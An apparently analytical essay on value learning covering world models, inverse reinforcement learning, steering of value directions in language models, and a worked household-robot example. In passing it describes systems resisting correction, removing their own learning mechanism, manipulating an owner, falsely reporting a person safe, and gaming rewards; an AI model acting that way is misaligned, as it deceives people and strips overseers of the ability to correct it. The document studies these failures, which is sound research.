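# Do the Most Capable AI Systems Have What Value Learning Needs?

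## What value learning asks of a learning system

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that learn from evidence what people value and act on it, so that programmers do not have to specify the values themselves. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, divides the task into learning human values and then acting in accordance with them, and credits the problem to Daniel Dewey and Nate Soares. Sotala complained that nobody had defined "human values" satisfactorily, and the complaint still partly applies. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a formal treatment, defines them only as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour". Here the term means whatever people care about, which is precise enough for asking what machinery a system would need.

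The idea grew out of a worry about agents that maximise reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, observed that such an agent has reward as its goal, which is not a human goal. Dewey proposed agents that begin without knowing what they should maximise and treat their observations as evidence about it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why hand-written goals fail. One example is Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have a powerful system bring about as much recognised happiness as it can. The easiest way to score well is to manufacture enormous numbers of smiling animatronic dolls. If the dolls are forbidden, the system moves on to the next easiest trick, because it is still maximising the same count. Soares proposed building systems that learn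 values from examples, much as image recognition systems learn what a cat looks like without anyone being able to write down a rule for it.

Stuart Russell reaches much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of evidence about them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

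### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the network comes to detect edges, shapes and faces without anyone programming it to. Kinds of training differ mainly in what counts as a mistake.

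In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, usually from a person. In unsupervised (or self-supervised) learning, the system predicts one part of unlabeled data from another, such as the next word of a sentence or a hidden patch of an image, and the data already contain the answer. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a number, the reward, after each action, but isn't given the right answer.

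A reinforcement learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the system learns by adjusting this function to get more reward over time. Later reward usually counts for less, so the system tries to maximise a discounted sum, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value function estimates this sum from a given state onwards.

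The word "value" in that name is misleading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. A full dust bag therefore has high value for this robot in the technical sense, though no person values it. Sotala does think the two notions are connected in people, and suggests that human values are mental concepts through which the brain encodes its own value function. But this is a hypothesis about brains, and it doesn't justify inferring human values from a machine's value function.

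A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the present state and an action; it approximates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the world, and reports that researchers still disagree on what such a model should predict. Sensors show only part of any scene, so a useful world model also keeps an estimate of the rest, such as what is in a closed drawer. A planner compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and picks one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that treating them as one hides whether a failure came from wrong predictions, wrong objectives or poor search.

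Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, self-supervised stage, the network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a vast body of text. In the second, called post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant or agent using example answers and reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier they came largely from bigger models and more data. In value learning, knowledge of what people care about seems likely to come from the first stage, and any tendency to act on that knowledge from the second.

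### Six parts

Soares's report contains a rough sketch of a value learner. It builds a causal model of its world, uses the model to work out which outcomes its actions could bring about, rates those outcomes, and takes the action that leads to the best one. When certain observations arrive, the ratings change. Pulling that sketch apart a little further gives six jobs:

1. A world model that contains the things people care about.
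2. Inference from evidence to values.
3. An evaluator that scores predicted states of the world by those values.
4. A planner.
5. A link that makes the score govern behaviour.
6. Revision, when the system learns that it was wrong.

This is a working division for comparing systems. It is not standard, and others would also work. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, has a shorter list of what a general agent needs, consisting of a predictive world model, a planning engine and a critic. Cannell finds all three in the human brain and in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent. They match the world model, planner and evaluator above. Cannell's agent presumably acts on its critic's scores and keeps learning, so a link and some sort of revision are implicit. But the list doesn't specify where the critic's standards come from or whether anyone can correct them. A critic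 that has learned the vacuum robot's reward would therefore meet Cannell's requirement, even though it is useless for a value learner.

One network may do several of these jobs. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that had learned the survival game Crafter by a common reinforcement learning method with no separate world model. They changed only one thing in a game scene and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward moved. After long training, the critic distinguished a diamond that was merely present from one the agent could collect, which typically takes tools such as a pickaxe. The critic had therefore learned some knowledge of how the game works. Assessing a system means checking whether any part of it does the job of a world model, because the lack of a box labelled "world model" in its diagram proves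 little.

### The worn letter

A household robot has been told to tidy a flat while the owner is out. Beside the bed it finds a sheet of paper, brown at the edges and nearly torn through along one fold. It is a letter from the owner's late father that the owner treasures, but nobody has mentioned it to the robot.

If the robot's world model has a single category for loose paper, it cannot distinguish the letter from last week's pizza menu, and no later component can recover the difference. An evaluator computes its score from the world model's state, so two states that are identical in the model get the same score. The model needs the general concept of a keepsake, an object that people keep for its history and that a fresh printout does not replace. It also needs to represent the fact that paper in the recycling is pulped.

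A system that has the notion of a keepsake must still infer whether this sheet is one, and appearance alone is weak evidence. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that current vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, recognise objects but cannot reliably work out facts specific to one person, such as an object's emotional value. In the system it presents, the owner wears smart glasses that share their view with a robot, which asks about an object while the owner is handling it. In a trial with 18 people, 11 ranked this approach above teaching the robot unprompted or answering questions after the task.

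A system can also learn about a person's values from the state of their room when they are out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves. Its algorithm estimates how likely a person pursuing each candidate reward function would have been to leave the room in its present state, and favours the candidates that make that state likely. This is related to inverse planning, which infers goals from actions. In simulation, the robot spared a vase that nobody had told it to spare, since a person who did not care about vases would probably have broken it by then. It smashed another that stood well away from the person's usual path, because that vase's survival was no evidence of whether the person cared about it. Similarly, a fold worn through by years of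 rereading is good evidence that a letter matters to its owner, but a letter that matters just as much and came this morning would leave no such trace. The experiments also used toy worlds in which the researchers supplied the dynamics and relevant features by hand, so the system did not have to learn a world model.

Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that the owner treasures the letter. It still needs an evaluator to turn this knowledge into a ranking of possible outcomes, with a tidy flat and the letter in a drawer at the top, and a tidy flat with the letter gone somewhere below an untidy one. Without an evaluator, the robot might predict the owner's grief in detail but not rank the outcome without grief any higher. A faulty evaluator can do more damage than a missing one. Soares quotes Russell's remark that a system optimising a function of $n$ variables, where the objective depends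 on only $k$ of them, will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. If the score counts objects on the floor, the letter's survival is one of the remaining variables. If the score tracks how content the owner seems, a good forgery in the drawer would score as well as the real letter. Soares gives a grimmer example, in which a system abandons its operator's friend in a dangerous place and reports that the friend is safe. The score has to depend on the letter itself, which requires identifying what represents the letter in a learned model that nobody designed by hand, and this is a case of the pointing problem.

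The letter can be destroyed in several steps, none of them obviously destructive. The robot puts loose paper in a grey box, a neighbour carries the box downstairs on Tuesday, and a lorry takes the paper to be pulped on Wednesday. A system that scores only the next state scores a tidier floor and a letter intact in a box. A planner runs the world model a few steps further, predicts the pulping, and compares that outcome with putting the letter in the drawer or leaving it alone until the owner is back. A trained habit of keeping handwriting out of the grey box would also save the letter, as long as the training covered that kind of danger.

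A system can do all of this without any effect on its behavior. For example, an older routine for clearing floors might control the robot's arm while the evaluator's terrible score for throwing away a letter sits unused in memory. Soares compares this to contraception. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Understanding an intention doesn't give a system a motive to serve it, so someone has to build or train that link.

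When the owner comes home, the robot's scores may have to change, perhaps because it took all old paper for treasure and filed forty receipts, or because the owner no longer wants to keep the letter. A system that takes its highest-rated action may resist this change, because it rates the prospect of correction by its present scores, and by those scores a future with different scores is worse. Soares points out that removing the learning mechanism can therefore come out as the best available action. Manipulating the owner can too, since a robot that talks the owner out of caring about the letter has made its own task easier. Value learning can also fail when the system's world model improves and no longer contains the things its evaluator was defined to score. Soares imagines a system that learns to make diamond, which its programmers define by carbon atoms. It then adopts a physics of protons,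 neutrons and electrons, fails to find any "atoms" in it, and becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

Russell's answer to the first of these troubles is to keep the machine uncertain and open to evidence. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the sheet is precious. Binning a worthless sheet is worth 1, binning a precious one is worth −100, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Binning then averages $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1$, so the robot leaves the sheet alone. If the robot can ask first, and asking subtracts 0.5 for the bother, it gets permission to bin the sheet nine times in ten. The average is then $0.9 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.4$, which is better than either binning without asking or leaving the sheet alone. Russell grants that a machine may average over its uncertainty when nothing can ever resolve it, but when more evidence may arrive, averaging removes the reason to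 ask.

### Learning values and acting on them

Discussions of value learning often fail to separate whether a system could learn human values from whether it would act on them. Learning them depends on the system's world model and powers of inference, while acting on them depends on the evaluator, the planner and the link. Revision matters for both. If a language model writes a perceptive paragraph about keepsakes, the paragraph is evidence about whether the model could learn human values, but very little evidence about whether it would act on them.

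Acting on someone's values is also different from adopting them as one's own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but should not start wanting coffee for itself. In their game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and the robot learns what that reward consists of.

In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) measured separately whether models recognise which value an action serves and whether they act on the value they are given. They built 8,707 household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that serve different values. In one, a robot is clearing out a storage area while the owner lingers over a box of mementos. They gave the scenes to ten vision-language models used in robotics and told each model which value to put first. When that value matched the model's default choice,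 the models picked a fitting action 65 to 80 per cent of the time. When it conflicted with the default, they did so only 13 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. This was partly because the models misjudged which value an action served. But even when a model identified the value correctly in the conflicting cases, it chose as instructed only 16 to 29 per cent of the time.

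This is a very clear example of a missing link, though with some reservations. Most of these models are small, with two to eight billion parameters (adjustable weights), so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. The test also gave the models the value to serve, so they didn't have to infer it. And further training on the same kind of scene narrowed the gap fairly easily, raising one of the smallest models' scores from 18 to 78 per cent in the conflicting cases.

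Good behaviour can also wrongly suggest that a system has learned someone's values. A robot with a fixed rule against throwing away handwriting will save the letter every time, though it has learned nothing about its owner. Its rule doesn't cover the father's old wristwatch, which a robot that had learned why the letter matters to its owner would probably keep too.

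## What predictive learning captures about human values

Self-supervised learning seems the most likely source of a world model that contains the things people care about, but a network trained this way learns about human values only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions.

### From the next word to hidden causes

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so confident wrong predictions are penalized most. Grammar determines some tokens, but others depend on unstated facts, including what somebody wants.

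Take a story in which a woman clearing out a desk picks up a letter. Whether she keeps it depends on whether she treasures it, which the reader doesn't yet know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of the characters in such scenes treasure the letter, that 90 per cent of these keep it, and that 10 per cent of the others do. The chance that she keeps it is then $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$. Now she reads it through first, as 80 per cent of those who treasure a letter do, and 20 per cent of the others. The chance that she treasures it rises to

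$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2} \approx 0.57,$$

and the chance that she keeps it rises to about 0.56. A network that makes this adjustment has a lower average penalty than one that doesn't, so training pushes the weights towards it. Something inside the network then has to vary with how likely she is to treasure the letter, although nobody asked for a representation of treasuring.

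*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the general form of this calculation. It treats the data as the output of a process that moves among hidden states and emits a token at each move. A predictor cannot see the states, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each of them. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is a belief state. If the matrix $T^{(z)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting token $z$ while moving from one state to another, then seeing $z$ changes the belief state to

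$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as with the letter, but with any number of hidden states.

A hidden cause may not affect the next token. The woman's feelings about the letter, for example, might not affect the text for a page. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) explains why a network trained only to predict the next token should represent such causes anyway. Two belief states that give the same probabilities for the next token may give different ones after more text, and a network that doesn't distinguish the two states will predict worse at that point.

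*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves, however, that what a next-token predictor passes to its output stage can fall short of a belief state, even when it is trained to predict several tokens at once. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has access to the earlier text at every step, so it can work out a hidden cause when needed instead of storing it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tries to close this gap by also training the network to predict its own next internal state. The gap seems tolerable for value learning, because the network still has a concept that it works out only when needed, though the concept may be missing from the place where researchers look.

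The argument also applies to video. A network predicting the next seconds of a kitchen scene predicts more accurately if it represents that the person at the counter wants coffee. But most of what changes between frames depends on light, surfaces and motion, so representing what people want probably improves prediction less in video than in text, which is largely about people.

### The pointing problem

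John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether ordinary progress in deep learning might produce systems that pursue human values without any special technique. Wentworth starts with an extreme case, a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of humans. The simulation predicts everything they do, including whatever depends on their values, so in one sense it contains those values just as the physical humans do. But no variable in the simulation represents the values, so a programmer who wanted a planner to use them would have to specify which arrangements of molecules amount to, for example, someone treasuring a letter.

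Wentworth calls this missing specification the embedding of human values in the model. Finding it is the pointing problem. Better prediction cannot solve this problem because the simulation already predicts perfectly.

A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree" either. But networks trained for prediction often have something close to one, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of their activations (the numbers their units produce). Since this happens across many architectures and datasets, Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees themselves and proposes that "tree" is a natural abstraction.

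A natural abstraction is a concept that summarises whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. A tree's height and position have predictable effects across a field, but the exact position of a molecule in its bark does not, because the jostling of air molecules in between wipes out the signal. A simulation of every molecule doesn't need summaries, but a network with limited capacity does, and natural abstractions are the useful ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

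In an interview with AXRP, Wentworth described three parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis: many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they come from information that stays relevant at a distance. His "telephone theorem" gives the third part some mathematical support. It states that in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information still relevant at great distance is information preserved perfectly at each step. At the time, the theorems did not yet cover which learners would converge on summaries of this information. Value learning needs that convergence, but the evidence for it was more informal. Babies, for instance, learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By Wentworth's rough count, learning to recognise apples in a one-megabyte image by brute force would take about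 $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples, so babies must already have some notion of which things words are likely to refer to.

Wentworth argues that human values can be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from whatever heuristics helped people reproduce. Trees are also a biological mess, he argues, but "tree" is still a good summary of one. "Human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, and humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. *Alignment By Default* puts the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70 per cent. Even then, somebody would have to recognise the embedding, and Wentworth notes that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for.

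A system might learn to use a predictive model's embedding of human values without anyone locating it first. Suppose developers take a system with access to the predictive model and train it on data about what people want. The data are only a proxy for human values, since they record what some collection process picked up. But if the predictive model already has a simple embedding of human values, using it may be the easiest way to score well, and the system would then use real values as a stand-in for the developers' proxy. This works only if the data are good enough to make human values a useful guide but too noisy for the system to model the collection process. Wentworth grants that these two conditions may never hold together, and gives this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the simple embedding exists.

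Multiplying by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent. This is in line with the essay's estimate for the whole path, which is about 10 per cent, and perhaps half that in the long run. Wentworth thinks failure is most likely to come from trial and error, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to behave well also select for systems that only appear to.

### What people value and what they say they value

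One reader of the essay objected that a very good predictor with a concept of human values probably also has concepts of what people *say* about values, perhaps a separate one for each group whose talk it has to predict. If the training data come from what people say, one of those concepts will fit the data better than the concept of human values. Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers and the two concepts disagree about 50. If the marks follow what people say they value, a system using that concept matches all 1,000, while a system using their actual values matches 950. Random marking errors obscure the difference, but it shows up again with more data. Wentworth largely accepted the objection and confirmed that the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent came basically from this problem. Someone suggested removing, during training, the concepts of what people say, in the hope that they are easier to identify,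 but did not expect this to work.

How much this matters depends on how much people's words differ from their values. Wentworth thinks they differ a lot, and said on the AXRP podcast that someone who names kale salad as their favourite food is probably thinking about how the answer sounds. A network that correctly predicts that answer may have learned nothing about what the person enjoys eating.

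Wentworth also later narrowed the original claim. The 70 per cent was the probability that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and by then Wentworth put it at 85 per cent or more. Wentworth was less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between distant cultures. In the worn letter example, "keepsake" is an input. Most people who have the concept would agree on what counts as one, and learning it helps a system predict human text or behaviour. How much a keepsake should count against a tidy flat is a different kind of fact, and it varies from one owner to the next.

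This is probably a smaller loss for value learning than it first appears, because a system can later learn how much a particular owner values keepsakes from evidence about that owner.

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, is more optimistic about what prediction captures because, in Millidge's view, human values are mostly concepts in language, which people learn by prediction from the culture around them. On this account, innate rewards such as food and shelter train behaviour strongly while they are scarce, but give little guidance once a person has enough of them. People then fall back on what they *should* do, and they have learned what "should" covers from years of hearing other people talk. Parents and peers discuss values constantly, so concepts such as honesty become prominent in the brain's world model. Words like "good" and "right" already have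 positive associations, which spread to the concepts that people habitually mention alongside them.

If Millidge is right, a network trained to predict human text learns its value concepts from much the same material as people do, and should end up with similar ones. Millidge therefore thinks that learning the concepts is probably the easiest problem in alignment, and that making a system act on them is the most uncertain one. The account also weakens the objection about what people say, because it treats what people say as part of their values. It doesn't remove the objection, because Millidge agrees that people often act against the values they profess. But Millidge sees this as an advantage for AI, which could learn the professed values without the hunger and temptation that compete with them in people.

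Millidge calls the theory speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. It does explain some awkward facts about people's values, such as their contradictions and the way a conversation can change them. But it accounts better for valuing honesty or tradition than for the owner's attachment to the letter. The owner may have learned from others that people keep their parents' letters, but the attachment to this one presumably has more to do with the father than with any talk about keepsakes.

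### Value directions in language models

Researchers can test Wentworth's prediction of a simple embedding. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If a model has a simple embedding of a value, texts that express the value should differ from texts that don't along a direction in the space of these lists.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, looked for such directions for ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, among them security, tradition and achievement. They had GPT-4o write about 100 pairs of short texts per value, one expressing the value and one its opposite. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations $e$ and outputs

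$$P(e) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top} e + b),$$

the probability that the text expresses the value. The weights $w$, scaled to length one, give the value's direction $v$. To steer the model, they replaced $e$ with $e + \epsilon v$ while it was writing, choosing the smallest $\epsilon$ that made the probe confident.

The first probe for "security" partly learned to detect digital and financial topics, because the positive examples kept mentioning them and the negative ones didn't. Jin and colleagues fixed this by having GPT-4o rewrite each positive example into its opposite while keeping the setting the same. When they translated the resulting directions back into words, the one for achievement gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and the one for hedonism gave "indulge" and "treats". The words for other values were mixed with meaningless fragments of code.

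Steering worked fairly well. Three people judged answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and found that 79 to 87 per cent of the steered answers favoured the intended value, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when the prompt asked for the value instead. Steering still worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejected the value. But it also lowered the model's score on exam questions unrelated to values from 47.6 to 27.2 per cent. The score recovered to 45.5 per cent only when a separate classifier switched the steering off for such questions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) extends steering to several values at once by adding a vector for each value selected, but someone still has to find out which values to select.

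A direction that changes the model's answers may not represent the value. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) checked this using Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. With 20 values on the circle, two values $k$ steps apart should have directions with a similarity of about $\cos(18^\circ \times k)$, which is close to 1 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The paper extracted directions by seven methods and compared their similarities with these predictions.

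In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has had only predictive training, the best method averaged activations over many contrasting examples and reached a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. That leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in similarity unexplained. Methods that search directly for whatever vector produces the desired output had correlations between 0.03 and 0.12, no better than chance, though Abootorabi and colleagues report that they steered the model about as well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found a model's concept of a value. In the post-trained version, the best correlation was only 0.33, which suggests that the structure comes from prediction and that later training weakens it.

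*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also studied base models, with between one and seven billion parameters. It trained a probe for each of six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, which a theory in moral psychology treats as the foundations of moral judgement. The probes' six directions were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This arrangement appeared early in training, well before the probes reached their full accuracy. The models did not clearly reproduce the theory's division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups, although the test was too weak to rule it out. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the training text, which is roughly what one would expect if it comes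 from learning to predict that text.

A linear probe that succeeds on new text shows that the model's activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can read out. Success on the training examples shows almost nothing, because a probe with far more adjustable numbers than examples can nearly always separate them, even with random labels. Reblitz-Richardson's probes each had 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training examples, so the evidence has to come from the held-out examples, of which there were eight pairs for each concern.

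A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of check, testing its directions on human-labelled Reddit posts and then using them to steer the model.

None of these experiments can distinguish a concept of what people value from a concept of what people say they value. The directions come from contrasts between sentences, many of them written by other language models, and both concepts would separate those sentences equally well. A useful test would need cases where what people value differs from what they say they value, as with the kale salad.

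### Moral good and other kinds of good

Values also have to stay separate from each other. People call a deed, a sentence and a watch "good" in different senses and rarely confuse them. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned an irrelevant object at different prices, such as a \$25 Casio or a \$7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. In both of the resulting sets of 68 sentences, moral value was almost unrelated to the other kind of value. About 41 people rated each sentence in the grammar set for both morality and grammar, on scales from −10 to 10, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05.

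The models' moral ratings nearly always correlated with people's at 0.97 or above, but morality often distorted their other ratings. For example, people gave a grammar score of 8.22 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave it −3.77. The table shows results for some of the models Cho and colleagues tested. A model that kept the three kinds of value apart would score near zero in the first two columns and near one in the last.

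| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
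| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The strongest models in the study hardly show the confusion. Size alone does not explain this, since parameter count had almost no correlation with entanglement across the models, and models from the same family tended to resemble one another.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the moral direction was distorting price ratings in three open models. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmful actions from those for virtuous ones, then reversed each activation's component along it while the model rated prices. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The model had encoded some information about what the objects cost, and moral information was interfering with it. A planner that used this model's economic scores would undervalue a watch because someone nearby had committed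 a crime.

The overlap appeared in the activations of both the base and post-trained versions of these three models, so predictive training is enough to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the word "good", which appears in text about all three kinds of value. The overlap resembles the spread of positive charge that Millidge describes in people, but the people in this study kept morality and grammar separate without difficulty.

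Researchers could not run the same check on the closed models because their activations are not public. These models' clean ratings might come from representations that keep the kinds of value separate throughout, or from a correction in later layers. Cho and colleagues tentatively favor the second explanation because embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, still mixed moral with grammatical value. But those networks did not produce the ratings, so they are fairly weak evidence about what GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro represents internally.

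## Inferring values from what people do and say

Once a network has learned what a keepsake is, most of its evidence about which things a particular owner treasures comes from what that owner does and says.

The standard technical approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make sense of it. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Psychologists developed a close relative of this idea to explain how people understand one another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that an observer infers goals from actions by working backwards through a model of how a roughly rational agent turns goals into actions. Baker and colleagues call this method inverse planning in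 *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). An observer who knows the goal can also predict what the agent will do when circumstances change, which a record of past habits would not reveal.

### What keeping the letter reveals

Both methods need a rule that connects goals to actions. The simplest rule is that people always do what is best for their goals, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Much of the work therefore assumes that people are noisily rational:

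$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is how well things should turn out, by the standards of goal $g$, if the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost never make a mistake. For any $\beta$ in between, they make trivial mistakes often and costly ones rarely. After seeing an action, the observer updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

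$$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid s, g)\, P(g)$$

The reward models that developers train on people's comparisons of answers usually rest on the same formula, with two options to choose from.

Suppose the robot watches the owner clear out the bedside table. For someone who treasures the letter, keeping it has a utility of 2 and discarding it 0. For someone who doesn't, keeping it has a utility of 0 and discarding it 1, because it is clutter. With $\beta = 1$, the first person keeps the letter with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$ and the second with probability $e^0/(e^0 + e^1) \approx 0.27$. If the robot starts at even odds and sees the owner keep the letter, the probability that the owner treasures it becomes

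$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77.$$

If the owner keeps it again at the next clear-out, the probability rises to 0.91.

These results depend on $\beta$ as well as on what the owner did. At $\beta = 3$, seeing the letter kept once would raise the probability to 0.95, and at $\beta = 0$ it would stay at 0.5. The robot cannot determine $\beta$ from the owner's choices alone, because $\beta$ only appears multiplied by the utilities. An owner with $\beta = 2$ and a utility of 1 for keeping the letter behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ and a utility of 2. This doesn't matter much for ranking one person's options, but it matters more if the robot has to weigh one flatmate's wish to keep a letter against another's wish for a tidy floor.

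The sum in the formula runs over all the options the person had, so the observer has to know them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of two people sharing one burrito at a food truck. An onlooker's conclusions about them depend on what else the onlooker thinks they could have done. Similarly, if someone keeps a letter in a room with no bin, an observer learns little about whether they treasure it.

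The observer also has to calculate $Q$ from the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. In the same way, an owner who puts the letter in the grey box may want to keep it and think that the box is for storage. A robot that knows the paper in the box will be pulped, and assumes that the owner knows too, would wrongly conclude that the owner wants the letter destroyed.

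### The same behaviour from opposite values

Now suppose that the owner hates the letter, so that keeping it has a utility of −2 and discarding it 0. Suppose also that $\beta = -1$, which means that the owner tends to choose whatever is worse for them. The probability of keeping the letter is then

$$\frac{e^{(-1)(-2)}}{e^{(-1)(-2)} + e^{0}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 0.88,$$

the same as for an owner who treasures it. Watching more clear-outs won't help, because the two hypotheses give the same probability for every choice.

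Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

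The observer is assumed to know the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so better prediction cannot help here, just as it cannot help with the pointing problem. Acting cautiously cannot guarantee low regret either, where regret is the gap between the best possible result and the one the observer gets. Whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

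When too many hypotheses fit the evidence, researchers usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A program for the pair $(-p, -R)$ needs only the program for $(p, R)$ and an instruction to reverse both signs, where $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. The two programs are therefore about the same length, so researchers cannot use simplicity to decide whether the owner treasures the letter or hates it.

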